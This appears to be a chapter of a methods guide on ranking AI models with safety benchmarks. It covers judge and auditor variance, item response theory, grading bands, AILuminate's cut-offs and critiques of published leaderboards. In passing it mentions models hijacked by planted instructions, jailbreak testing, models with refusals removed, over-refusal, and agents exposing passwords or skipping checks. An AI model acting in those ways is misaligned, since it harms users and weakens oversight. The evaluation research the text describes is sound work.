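In multi-turn tests, another language model, the auditor, often plays the user and tries to draw out unsafe behaviour. In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) studied how much the auditor and the judge affect the scores when there are no correct labels to compare against. They tested models of three sizes on eight Norwegian scenarios, using a normal version of each model and one with its refusals removed. They used auditors and judges of up to four sizes and ran each combination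 ten times.

For each factor, they report partial eta squared, which is the variation linked to that factor divided by the sum of that variation and the unexplained remainder. It was 0.52 for the tested model, 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These values needn't add up to 1 because each has a different denominator. The tested model therefore accounted for about 2.7 times as much variation as the auditor and 3.3 times as much as the judge. When the team added GPT-5 as an auditor and judge, the values became 0.46, 0.39 and 0.18, and the tested model accounted for only about 1.3 times as much variation as the auditor.

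Gautam and colleagues argue that differences between judges matter less for comparisons, since a harsh judge lowers every model's score. But a different auditor can change the gaps between models' scores. With GPT-5 as auditor, the normal models all scored within a narrow band, which hid the differences between them.

However, the analysis doesn't show how often the order would change. It estimates one fixed effect for each auditor and each judge, which moves all the tested models up or down together. The order changes only when an auditor or judge affects some models differently from others, such as when a judge is harsh on just one model, and the analysis leaves those differences in the unexplained variation. It also used a single set of scenarios, so it can't show how much the choice of scenarios matters.

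### Weights and overlapping benchmarks

Gautam and colleagues also compared two model families, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. Borealis's average safety score was 0.8 to 14.2 points higher across all four sizes. But in the language category, its critical failure rate was 2.5 to 3.8 percentage points higher than Gemma's at three of the four sizes. An agency that cares most about critical failures in Norwegian-language use could therefore prefer Gemma.

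The same problem arises when a leaderboard averages several benchmarks. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) ran 12 models on four tests and found no evidence that the tests rank models alike. Llama 4 Maverick was by far the easiest to hijack with planted instructions, yet it had one of the lowest rates of misaligned behaviour on another test. With only 12 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate correlation between tests, so its result is weak evidence that the tests are unrelated.

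Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, have much more data. Their study, with co-authors at the UK AI Security Institute, covers eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. Item response theory comes from educational testing and estimates the ability of the test-taker together with the properties of each question. Here the test-takers are language models, and the chance that a model passes a prompt is

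probability of passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the prompt's difficulty and *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model one unit above a prompt's difficulty passes 73% of the time if *a* is 1 and 95% of the time if *a* is 3.

The team estimated each model's ability separately on each benchmark, then compared the abilities of the 134 models with complete scores. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both test refusal of harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both correlated negatively (−0.67 to −0.77) with OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests that look harmful. A single underlying ability explained 47% of the variance across the benchmarks. Three abilities, which the team calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%, although some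 statistical criteria favoured using two.

An unweighted average of the eight scores therefore counts refusal several times and then partly cancels it with OR-Bench-Hard. Reversing OR-Bench-Hard makes the average more consistent. With that change, the ranking from 25 random prompts had a correlation of 0.82 with the full ranking, up from 0.65. But the reversed score rewards models for refusing harmless requests, which few buyers want. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues recommend reporting the abilities separately and justifying the weights in any average.

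The choice of benchmarks can matter more than their weights. *BenchScope* (2026) ranked the models on every subset of four from six capability benchmarks. Kendall's tau between these rankings and the full ranking ranged from 0.76 to 0.94.

### Does item response theory sharpen comparisons?

Adaptive testing can make short tests more efficient by choosing each prompt to suit the model's ability as estimated so far. On three of the eight benchmarks, ten adaptive prompts estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 prompts, the advantage shrank to between 4% and 21%. With 50, random prompts did as well or better on five of the eight.

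These errors are differences from the score on the full benchmark, which is itself a sample of possible prompts. A short test that reproduced the full score exactly would still have the full benchmark's sampling uncertainty.

High rank correlations can also hide swaps between neighbouring models. In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) reproduced full rankings with a correlation above 0.90 while cutting costs by at least 80%, wherever that correlation was attainable. They measured it on groups of ten models, and it would still be 0.94 if all ten swapped places with a neighbour.

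Spagliardi and colleagues also report that ability estimates separate models at the top of the scale. On one benchmark with 1,000 prompts, 67 of 77 models scored above 95%, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. A wider spread doesn't make the estimates more precise. Each prompt contributes information equal to *a*² × *P* × (1 − *P*), where *P* is the model's chance of passing, and the standard error is about 1 divided by the square root of the total. For 100 prompts with *a* = 1 and the same *P*, the standard error is 0.2 units if *P* is 50% and 1.0 unit if it is 99%. The estimates are therefore least certain for the safest models, whose failures are also too few to compare reliably.

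Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a 40-prompt test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs of models on at least one benchmark. A difference on one benchmark doesn't show which model is safer, because a model can do better than another on refusals and worse on over-refusal. The models also ranged from 1 billion to about a trillion parameters, so most pairs were far less alike than models ranked next to each other.

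An evaluator with six models and 100 new prompts can't use the method. The method would have to estimate 200 prompt parameters from 600 responses, and 67 of the prompts would contribute nothing because all six models passed or all six failed them. It works on established benchmarks whose prompts many other models have already answered.

### Running a sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis shows how much a ranking depends on such choices. Developers of country indices already use this approach. In an audit of one such index, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2017) varied the weights, the averaging formula and the treatment of missing values, and checked how the country ranks changed.

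The evaluator first lists the disputed choices and the defensible options for each. This has to happen before the results are known, because someone who has seen them can keep only the options that favour a preferred model. The list should include data-handling rules, which are easy to overlook. When Sarkar (2026) audited his own ranking of eight models in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, the rule for merging repeated measurements affected the scores of four.

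The evaluator then ranks the models under every combination of options. Changing one choice at a time can miss cases where two choices together change a model's rank more than either does alone.

Suppose the six-model test also had an "unclear" label, and 10 of its 100 prompts were about weapons. Each model has the same number of unsafe responses as before, but some responses previously labelled "safe" are now labelled "unclear".

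| Model | Unsafe, other hazards (90 prompts) | Unclear, other hazards | Unsafe, weapons (10 prompts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| B | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| C | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| D | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| E | 21 | 3 | 1 |
| F | 28 | 2 | 3 |

The evaluator can treat unclear responses in four ways and weight the prompts in two, either counting every prompt equally or giving half the total weight to weapons prompts and half to all other hazards. These choices produce eight rankings, each listed here from the safest model to the least safe.

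| Unclear responses | Equal weight per prompt | Equal weight per category |
|---|---|---|
| Count as safe | A, B, C, D, E, F | B, C, A, D, E, F |
| Count as half unsafe | B, A, C, D, E, F | B, C, D, A, E, F |
| Count as unsafe | B, C, A, D, E, F | B, C, D, A, E, F |
| Dropped | A, B, C, D, E, F | B, C, A, D, E, F |

A is first in only two of the eight rankings. When each category has equal weight, A's single failure on a weapons prompt adds 5 points to its unsafe rate, nine times as much as a failure on a prompt outside that category. Giving a small category a large weight also increases the sampling error.

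The report should put the range of ranks next to the rank interval, since they measure different kinds of uncertainty.

| Model | Original rank | Range across the eight scorings | Rank interval from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1–4 | 1–4 |
| B | 2 | 1–2 | 1–4 |
| C | 3 | 2–3 | 1–4 |
| D | 4 | 3–4 | 1–5 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 4–6 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 5–6 |

Another 100 prompts could still put B fourth, so its narrow range doesn't show that it is the safest model. B comes first in six of the eight rankings, but that doesn't mean it has a 75% chance of being safest, because the evaluator chose the options and adding more of one kind would change that share.

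As in Zhang's data, models at the ends of a ranking often keep their positions while those in the middle change places. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) reports each model's average, best and worst rank across combinations of benchmarks and scoring methods. One model was always among the three safest, and two models with their refusals removed were always among the four least safe. The ranks of seven models in between had standard deviations of 1.3 to 2.6 places.

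The rank intervals in the table apply only to the original scoring. A more complete analysis calculates a new rank interval under each of the eight scorings and reports the lowest and highest limits for each model. The resulting range is valid at the 95% level for any scoring the reader chose beforehand. McNemar's test can't handle half credit or unequal weights, but the evaluator can randomly swap the two models' results on each prompt and recalculate the gap, repeating this thousands of times. The p-value is the share of repetitions in which the gap is at least as large as the observed one, and Holm's correction applies to it as before.

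## When and how to report bands instead of an ordered list

If the data don't support every step from rank 1 to rank 6, an evaluator can report performance bands, which are groups of models with no order inside a group. The evaluator can set cut-offs on the unsafe rate and place each model by its own score, or test pairs of models and group those whose scores don't differ significantly. Bands with fixed cut-offs describe how often a model fails, while statistical groups show only which differences the test could detect. A model can therefore change statistical groups when the evaluator adds prompts or other models.

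### AILuminate's five grades

AILuminate, the MLCommons benchmark, uses fixed cut-offs. Its official safety test has 12,000 private prompts per language, according to MLCommons, and covers 12 hazard categories. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes how version 1.0 grades a system, mostly by dividing its unsafe rate by that of a reference system.

| Grade | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|
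| Excellent | At most 0.1%, whatever the reference |
| Very Good | At most 0.5 times the reference |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference |
| Fair | From 1.5 to just under 3 times the reference |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference |

MLCommons sets the reference at the second-lowest unsafe rate among models with fairly open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters, so at least two of these models always get a grade of Good or better. The 0.1% limit for Excellent was an ideal that no system had reached. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* grades 15 systems from 2024 in English, with four rated Very Good, eight Good, two Fair and one Poor. It lists the systems within each grade alphabetically, which avoids suggesting a ranking.

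Because the cut-offs depend on the reference, a grade doesn't represent a fixed level of safety. Ghosh and colleagues expect the reference to improve over time, so a system whose unsafe rate stays the same could fall from Very Good to Good. Grades in different languages are hard to compare for the same reason. MLCommons grades Gemma 2 9B Very Good in English but Good in French, yet it may not fail more often in French, since the reference rate may differ. Gemma and Phi 3.5 Mini are the only small open models on the French list. If they set the reference, neither could have been graded below Good, however often it failed.

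*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) keeps the five-grade scale largely unchanged but uses it to measure how well models resist prompts that try to bypass their safeguards. It now counts models of up to 31 billion parameters as small and has a new definition of an unsafe response. The judge gives each response two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable and one for how far it helps someone carry it out. For nine of the 11 hazards, a 2 on either score makes the response unsafe.

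That test starts from 264 prompts, 24 per hazard, which MLCommons also sends unmodified as a baseline. The cut-off for Excellent is 0.1% unsafe responses, which is less than one response out of 264, so a model needs a perfect score to be rated Excellent on the baseline. A perfect score on 264 independent prompts is compatible with a true unsafe rate of up to 1.4%, 14 times the cut-off.

### How judge errors affect the grades

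Ghosh and colleagues regard evaluator error as the largest source of uncertainty they have observed. Their evaluator is a group of models designed to miss few unsafe responses, so it often flags safe ones. They use its two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for a system's score, and they acknowledge that this error band can span several grades. The public list still gives each system a single grade, with a general warning about uncertainty.

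They also argue that false alarms raise the reference system's score too, which substantially reduces the effect on grades. This is only partly right, because an equal false-positive rate cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's rate from another's, but not when they divide the rates. The next table applies the invented judge, with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, to systems compared with a reference whose true unsafe rate is 4%. The judge puts that reference at 8.4%.

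| True unsafe rate | True ratio | Correct grade | Judged rate | Judged ratio | Grade received |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | Excellent | 5.0% | 0.60 | Good |
| 1% | 0.25 | Very Good | 5.9% | 0.70 | Good |
| 4% | 1 | Good | 8.4% | 1.00 | Good |
| 8% | 2 | Fair | 11.8% | 1.40 | Good |
| 12% | 3 | Poor | 15.2% | 1.81 | Fair |

False alarms move both better and worse grades towards Good. With this judge, even a perfectly safe system couldn't be graded Very Good. AILuminate's evaluator can't be distorting the ratios this strongly, since four systems were graded Very Good. But no system can meet the 0.1% limit if the judge wrongly flags more than about one safe response in 1,000, unless the evaluator corrects the scores.

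### The same cut-offs on 100 prompts

With 12,000 prompts, chance in the choice of prompts moves a score only slightly. With 100 it can move a model across a whole grade. Suppose B and C are the only small open models in the six-model example. C has the higher unsafe rate of the two, 9%, and becomes the reference. An approximate 95% interval for another model's ratio to C runs from the ratio divided by *f* to the ratio multiplied by *f*, where

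*f* = exp(1.96 × √(*k* / (*x*₁ × *x*₂)))

Here *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the two models' counts of unsafe responses, and *k* is the number of prompts that only one of the models fails. For A and C, *k* is 7, so *f* is exp(1.96 × √(7/36)), or 2.37.

| Model | Ratio to C | Grade | 95% interval for the ratio | Grades in the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.44 | Very Good | 0.19–1.05 | Very Good, Good |
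| B | 0.78 | Good | 0.47–1.27 | Very Good, Good |
| D | 1.56 | Fair | 0.98–2.47 | Good, Fair |
| E | 2.44 | Fair | 1.43–4.19 | Good, Fair, Poor |
| F | 3.44 | Poor | 1.94–6.12 | Fair, Poor |

Only the reference model has an interval that fits inside one grade. The reference's own score is also subject to chance, and a change in it moves every cut-off. If C had failed 7 prompts instead of 9, A would drop to Good and E to Poor even though their responses were the same.

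### Groups formed from tests

Rankings of schools and hospitals have raised similar problems. In *League Tables and Their Limitations* (1996), the statisticians Harvey Goldstein and David Spiegelhalter showed that the intervals around the ranks were often too wide to put most of the institutions in order. They thought the tables could at best identify extreme cases to investigate further.

In the annual WMT evaluations, people assess the output of competing machine-translation systems, and the organizers publish a ranked list divided into groups. They draw a line between two groups only where every system above it significantly outperforms every system below it. Systems in the same group count as tied.

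*TraceDance* (Min, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents and found three groups of this kind. The team collected recorded sessions in which an agent had behaved badly, for example by exposing a password or skipping a necessary check. Nine models continued the sessions from just before the mistake, and three judge models graded the next step. The team built 107 small benchmarks this way, most of them for one type of behaviour, and resampled them 5,000 times to get intervals for the models' ranks by pass rate.

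| Models | Pass rate | 95% rank interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 33.5% | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 29.3% | 2–4 |
| GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.6-Sol | 27.2–28.6% | 2–5 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro, MiniMax-M3, Kimi-K3, Qwen3.7-Max | 22.9–23.5% | 6–9 |

Opus forms a group of its own, the models ranked second to fifth form another, and the remaining four form the last. Opus leads DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 4.2 points, with an interval of 1.7 to 6.6. GPT-5.6-Sol, at the bottom of the middle group, leads Doubao by 3.7 points, with an interval of 0.9 to 6.4. Neighbouring models within a group don't differ significantly.

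The evidence for the first boundary is stronger than for the second. The intervals imply p-values of about 0.0008 and 0.008, and only the first is below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0014 for the 36 pairs among nine models. The second boundary, between GPT-5.6-Sol and Doubao, would also fail under Holm's method. Even if the other 23 pairs from different groups all passed first, its threshold would be 0.05/13, or 0.0038. The rank intervals come from a bootstrap, which tends to make them too narrow for nearly equal models.

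Another approach defines only a top tier. *MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on tasks from German public administration. It calculated a 95% interval for each model's score and placed a model in the top tier if its interval overlapped the leader's.

| Task | Neighbouring pairs with separate intervals | Models in the top tier |
|---|---|---|
| Summarization | 7 of 38 | 1 |
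| Question answering | 2 of 38 | 16 |
| Topic extraction | 1 of 38 | 7 |
| Average of the three | 6 of 38 | 10 |

A buyer can choose among the 16 models in the top tier for question answering by energy use or transparency, but the size of that tier depends on the method. If two independent scores have equal standard errors, requiring that their 95% intervals not overlap is equivalent to a test with a significance threshold of about 0.006. This threshold is too strict for one planned comparison and too lenient for all 38 comparisons with the leader. The overlap rule also ignores the pairing between scores, so it can miss many real differences. In *TraceDance*, it would put five of the nine agents in the top tier, whereas a paired comparison puts only Opus there.

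The size of a tier also depends on how the datasets are weighted, not just on the models. *MÖVE* gives each dataset equal weight, however small. When Dalerci and colleagues weighted the datasets by size, the top tier shrank from 16 models to 4 for question answering and from 7 to 1 for topic extraction. They kept equal weights so that their own German datasets would count fully and models trained on public test data would gain less, which is a reasonable choice.

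Dalerci and colleagues also recommend broad tiers because judges disagree. On the same outputs, scores from three judge models varied two to four times as much as repeated scores from one judge. The tiers in the table don't account for that variation, so some of their boundaries could move if a different judge were used.

### When ties don't form groups

Statistical groups work well when the scores fall into clusters with clear gaps, as those of Opus and the rest nearly do. The six-model example has no such gaps. After Holm's correction, the test can't separate D from A, B, C or E, yet A, B and C are significantly safer than E. "Not separated" therefore can't mean "equal", because D would then equal both A and E, which differ from each other.

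The same thing happens lower down, where E doesn't differ significantly from D or F, but D is significantly safer than F. Applied strictly, the machine-translation rule puts all six models in one group, which hides seven significant differences between them. It does so because any split of the list would separate at least one pair of models that don't differ significantly.

An evaluator can instead start a band with the safest model, add every model not significantly different from it, and repeat with the remaining models. This puts A to D in one band and E and F in the next. It preserves all seven significant differences but implies that D is safer than E, which the test didn't show.

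Overlapping groups avoid that mistake. Agricultural researchers have long marked such groups with letters, and two varieties that share a letter don't differ significantly. The six models need three letters:

| A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | a | a, b | b, c | c |

D shares one letter with A, B and C and another with E, but none with F. The letters show the results of all 15 tests exactly. They are harder to read than bands, though, and dozens of models can require many letters. Readers may also mistake a shared letter for proof that two models are equally safe.

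Leaving D unplaced is simpler. A, B and C then form one band and E and F another, and all six differences between the bands are significant. The only finding lost is that D is safer than F, which can go in a note. Leaving out E instead would lose three findings.

Reporting only rank intervals avoids grouping the models, but readers can learn little from the intervals about which models differ. The intervals for A (1–4) and E (4–6) overlap at rank 4, although A is significantly safer. Only A, B and C have intervals that don't overlap F's.

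| Format | Significant differences shown, of 7 | Differences implied without support |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered list | 7 | 8 |
| One group of six | 0 | 0 |
| Two bands, A–D and E–F | 7 | 1 |
| Overlapping groups | 7 | 0 |
| Two bands, with D unplaced | 6 | 0 |
| Rank intervals alone | 3 | 0 |

Overlapping groups lose no information, so they suit a technical report. Two bands with D unplaced lose a little information but are easier for a general reader to understand. Rank intervals work best alongside one of these formats.

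### Differences too small to matter

More prompts eventually cause the opposite problem, because any real difference, however small, becomes statistically significant on a large enough test, and the groups break up into single models. Suppose two models have true unsafe rates of 4.0% and 4.5% and disagree on 3% of prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the expected gap is 2.9 paired standard errors, which is enough for a significant result, but few buyers would choose between the models because of five extra failures per 1,000 responses.

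An indifference margin prevents this. If a model must lead by more than 2 points to count as safer, the two models above stay in the same band, because the 95% interval for their difference runs from about 0.2 to 0.8 points.

In the six-model example, all seven significant differences also exceed a margin of 2 points. With a margin of 5 points, five remain, and the test no longer places B or C ahead of E. These margin tests use the paired normal approximation with Holm's correction, so their counts are less certain than those from McNemar's test.

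As in an equivalence test, the evaluator should set the margin before seeing the results. Neuhof and Benjamini also allow a margin derived from the scores if the evaluator either uses one part of the data to choose it and another to test the models, or divides the allowed 5% error between the two steps.

A margin also allows a stronger kind of band. Models usually share a statistical group because the test did not detect a difference between them. If equivalence tests show that every two models in a band differ by less than the margin, the evaluator can say that the models are equally safe for practical purposes. This takes far more data, as the calculation for equivalence tests showed.

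Ties can still overlap when a margin is used. If three models have true unsafe rates of 4%, 5.5% and 7% and the margin is 2 points, the middle model is equivalent to both of the others, but those two are 3 points apart and so not equivalent to each other. More prompts can resolve ties caused by weak evidence, but these three models can't be sorted into separate bands however much data is collected.

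### Objections to bands

Bands hide information, and the loss can be serious on a large test. If AILuminate's reference had an unsafe rate of 2%, systems at 1.1% and 2.9% would both be graded Good, even though the difference between them on 12,000 prompts would be about ten standard errors. Publishing the unsafe rates and intervals next to the grades solves this. Grades for each hazard also help, because models in the same overall band can have different weaknesses. In *TraceDance*, Min and colleagues found that Opus led Kimi-K3 by ten points overall, but Kimi-K3 passed 57.8% of the cases that required applying a fix spelled out in an error message, while Opus passed 27.8%.

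Bands also allow a single failure to change a model's grade. With C as the reference, D is graded Fair with 14 failures but would have been graded Good with 13. The evaluator can reduce this problem by printing every grade that the interval covers, so that D appears as "Good to Fair". A buyer who must accept or reject a model still needs a cut-off, but can send borderline models for more testing.

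Statistical groups can also change abruptly after a small change in the data, and the points where this happens are harder to see. One more failure by D could have made the difference between A and D significant. The procedure that starts each band with the safest remaining model would then have produced three bands (A to C, D and E, and F) instead of two. Overlapping groups would have changed as well, but a table of the 15 p-values would show how close the result was.

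The most serious complaint about bands is that people can choose them to flatter a model. An evaluator who has seen the scores can put a cut-off just above a favoured model or pick the reference that gives it a better grade. Setting the rules before the test prevents both. A less obvious way to flatter a model is to run a small test, because weak evidence makes the top band larger. To counter this, the rules can admit a model to the top band only if the data show that it is within a set margin of the leader. With a 5-point margin, this rule would keep B out of A's band.

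No banding rule can account for models missing from the ranking. The French AILuminate page names three systems, from xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA, that met the inclusion criteria but were omitted because their providers had prohibited benchmarking or asked to be left out. Naming them at least shows readers that the list is incomplete.

### Choosing a format

The choice between these formats can follow a fixed procedure, which the evaluator should write down before testing.

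1. Check that the scores are comparable. The models need the same prompts, settings and scoring rules. If the judge's errors could differ between models by as much as the gaps in their scores, and the evaluator can't correct for that, report each model's result separately and make no comparison.
2. Ask whether the reader needs a level or an order. A buyer who will reject any model with an unsafe rate above 10% needs bands with a fixed cut-off, and each model should count as below it, above it or undetermined. Judged by its own Wilson interval, A is below 10%, E and F are above it, and B, C and D are undetermined. If the buyer picks a model after seeing all six results, A becomes undetermined too, because its simultaneous interval extends to 12.3%.
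3. If the reader needs an order, set the indifference margin, test every pair with a multiple-comparison correction, and repeat the tests under each defensible scoring rule. Keep only the differences that hold under all of them.
4. Choose the format from the differences that remain.

| Differences that remain | Format |
|---|---|
| Every neighbouring pair | Ordered list |
| All pairs on opposite sides of one or more lines through the list | Bands |
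| Some pairs, but no line separates the models completely | Partial order, shown with overlapping groups or an unplaced model |
| None | No ranking, only unsafe rates, intervals and the smallest gap the test could reliably detect |

An ordered list is justified if each model differs significantly from the next, because if A is safer than B and B is safer than C, A must be safer than C. The correction for multiple comparisons still has to cover all pairs, because the evaluator used the same data to determine which models were neighbours.

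Under the original scoring, the results of the six-model example support a partial order. The evaluator can report that A, B and C are safer than E and F, that D is safer than F, and that the test does not separate the other pairs. Ranking all six models would take much more data. If the observed rates were the true ones, separating just B from C with 80% power would require about 1,400 prompts under the Bonferroni threshold.

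## Judging a published safety ranking

Many published rankings omit the tests described so far, so readers have to do some of the checking themselves. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024 and found that only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 widely used AI benchmarks and found that 14 neither repeated their evaluations nor reported statistical significance or uncertainty.

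Both reviews cover AI benchmarks in general. The closest figures for safety come from a 2026 review of 210 benchmarks by Yu and colleagues, who found that most work on uncertainty concerns the reliability of judges and human raters. For example, their audit of AirBench showed that its developers checked the judge against people (kappa 0.86) but published refusal rates without confidence intervals.

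### Seven things to look for

A reader can work through a ranking in the following order. A missing item usually weakens the conclusions without removing all of them.

1. Find the number of independent prompts behind each score, allowing for families of related prompts. If the report omits it, the percentages may reveal it. Scores of 45.5% and 31.8%, for example, fit 10 and 7 out of 22. Without a count, nobody can tell whether a gap exceeds chance. Perfect scores depend on it most, as Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows. By her formula, no failures on 520 prompts favours a true unsafe rate of 0.5% over one of 1% by about 14 to 1, but 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. With 100 prompts, the first figure falls to 1.7 to 1.
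2. Check whether the evaluator repeated the prompts and what the intervals cover. *BioDisclose* (2026), a biomedical safety benchmark, specifies that its intervals reflect variation across scenarios, not across repeated responses. If a report mentions no repeats, the reader can assume one response per prompt and use the ordinary interval. If it counts every repeat as a new prompt, the reader should recalculate with the number of prompts.
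3. Identify the judge, its version and its instructions, and check whether it is also one of the ranked models. Without these details, the scores aren't comparable with those in another ranking. Gaps within the ranking can still be real if the judge treats all the models alike.
4. Look for the size and source of the validation set. If there isn't one, ask how unequal the judge's errors would have to be to produce the gap. Between two models that rarely fail, false-positive rates 3 points apart could explain a 3-point gap, which is quite plausible. A 27-point gap would take a very erratic judge.
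5. Find out which test the evaluator used. If there was none, scores and prompt counts are enough for an unpaired test. A gap that passes it would normally pass a paired test too, while a gap that fails it is undecided.
6. Count the pairs. A ranking of *k* models contains *k*(*k* − 1)/2 of them, and a reader can apply the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by that number.
7. Read the scoring rules, including how the evaluator treated unclear responses, weighted the categories and discarded prompts. If the weights are missing or doubtful, the safest comparisons are those in which one model does at least as well as the other in every category.

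A paper can report most of this in little space. *ShallowDefend* (2026), a paper on defending models in multi-turn conversations, lists the number of dialogues in each of its five safety tests (500 to 1,400) and gives a 95% Wilson interval for every model's score on each test. It also notes that one score comes from only 300 dialogues.

### Aymara's ranking of 20 models

In *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models*, Contreras (2025) ranked commercial models for the startup Aymara. Aymara's software wrote 25 prompts in each of ten domains, such as self-harm, misinformation, and privacy and impersonation, and judged the models' responses. Each model answered every prompt once. A second AI system found 24 prompts on which the software's judgments had been inconsistent, and Contreras removed them, leaving 226, or 20 to 25 per domain.

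A model's overall score is the unweighted average of its ten domain scores. Claude Haiku 3.5 came first with 86.2% safe responses, and Command R came last with 52.4%. The top five models are within 0.9 points of each other. One response moves the overall score by 0.4 to 0.5 points, so about two responses separate first place from fifth.

To check the judge, one person labelled 226 responses, about 11 per model, without seeing the judge's labels. The person and the judge agreed on 93% of them, with a kappa of 0.85. The published precision and sensitivity imply that the judge flagged 73 of 80 unsafe responses and 9 of 146 safe ones, a false-positive rate of 6.2% (Wilson interval 3.3% to 11.3%). Eleven responses per model are too few to show whether this rate is the same for all 20 models, and a difference of one point would be enough to reorder the top five. The check also excluded the inconsistent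 prompts, so it probably overstates the judge's accuracy on the full set.

Contreras then tested the differences between models, using each model's ten domain scores as its observations. An analysis of variance, which compares the variation between models with the variation within them, gave a p-value of 0.04. Tukey's test, which corrects for comparing all 190 pairs, showed no significant difference between any two models. He attributes this to having only ten scores per model.

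The choice of test also matters because the one used doesn't account for every model facing the same ten domains. Average scores ranged from 24% in privacy and impersonation to 96% in misinformation, and the test treats this variation as noise. The paper doesn't give a paired analysis, but its published statistics are enough to calculate one. Models account for 15% of the variation in the 200 domain scores, domains account for 64%, and the remaining 21% is the noise in a paired comparison. Removing the domain differences lowers the gap that Tukey's test requires for significance from about 41 points to about 21.

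A reader who cares only about these ten domains can use prompts as the unit instead. The standard error of a model's overall score is then approximately

√((*p*(1 − *p*) − 0.9 × *s*²) / 226)

where *p* is the overall score and *s* is the published standard deviation of the model's ten domain scores. Subtracting 0.9 × *s*² removes the differences between domains, which are fixed in this case. Command R has a standard error of 2.7 points. Only an unpaired check is possible here, because the paper reports percentages and not the result for each prompt.

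| Analysis | Source | Gap needed | Pairs separated, of 190 | Neighbours separated, of 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domains, unpaired, Tukey | Result published, gap calculated | About 41 points | 0 | 0 |
| Domains, paired, Tukey | Calculated | About 21 points | About 30 | 0 |
| Prompts, unpaired, Bonferroni | Calculated | 9 to 15 points | About 85 | 0 |

No analysis shows a significant difference between any two adjacent models in the ranking. The largest gap between neighbours is 7.1 points, between the last two models. Its unpaired p-value is 0.053 before any correction. Even if the two models' results had a correlation of 0.5, the p-value would be about 0.006, still well above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00026. The prompt-level analysis does show that each of the top six models is significantly safer than each of the bottom ten, but it assumes that the prompts are independent. That is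 doubtful because one program wrote all the prompts in a domain from the same short policy.

First place also depends on which domains the score includes. Claude Haiku 3.5 gave 10 safe responses to the 22 prompts on privacy and impersonation. Each of the next four models had a lowest domain score of 31.8%, or 7 out of 22. If those scores were also for privacy and impersonation, as seems likely, leaving out that domain would move Haiku from first to fifth.

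### Prolific's alignment leaderboard

Prolific's *Alignment Leaderboard* has a much better statistical plan. The company, which recruits people for research studies, tests models on 37 behaviours, such as resisting manipulation and accepting correction. A judge scores each conversation from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as a pass. The published method includes confidence intervals, paired tests and a Bonferroni correction, using the example of 12 models compared in 66 pairs. Prolific aims for 32 scenarios per behaviour to get 80% power to detect a medium effect.

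"Medium" here means a Cohen's *d* of 0.5, where *d* is the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. The number 32 fits a single paired comparison at the 5% threshold, since (1.96 + 0.84)²/0.5² is 31.4, but it doesn't allow for the correction. The accompanying paper, *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026), covers 24 models and 904 scenarios, or about 24 scenarios per behaviour. The next table uses the normal approximation to show how the correction would affect comparisons on one behaviour.

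| Pairs tested | Scenarios per behaviour | Power for a medium effect | Scenarios needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 81% | 32 |
| 66 | 32 | 30% | 71 |
| 276 | 24 | 10% | 85 |

These figures are slightly optimistic. A t-test, which accounts for the uncertainty in estimating the standard deviation from the same few scenarios, lowers the 30% to about 21%.

With 66 pairs and 32 scenarios, the smallest effect that the design would detect 80% of the time is a *d* of about 0.74. If the differences between two models vary about as much as the judge's scores do, that is one point on the five-point scale. Many important safety differences are smaller. In the six-model example, the 10-point gap between A and D is a *d* of 0.30, and the 22-point gap between C and F is a *d* of 0.50. The design would also miss rare failures. A model that passes all 32 scenarios for a behaviour could still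 fail up to 10.9% of the time.

The overall ranking has far more data because it pools all 904 scenarios. Petrova and Burden report that 216 of the 276 pairs of models differ significantly after Bonferroni correction. They also note that scores in the middle of the ranking are close, with ranks 6 to 18 spanning only 0.55 points on the five-point scale.

An unpaired check on the published pass rates separates about 187 pairs, which is consistent with their result, since pairing and the finer five-point scores should find more. It separates only two of the 23 pairs of neighbours:

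| Neighbours | Pass rates (published) | Unpaired p-value (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 (3rd) and Claude 4 Sonnet (4th) | 87.1% and 79.9% | 0.00003 |
| GPT-5 Mini (5th) and Gemini 3.0 Pro (6th) | 79.2% and 70.9% | 0.00004 |

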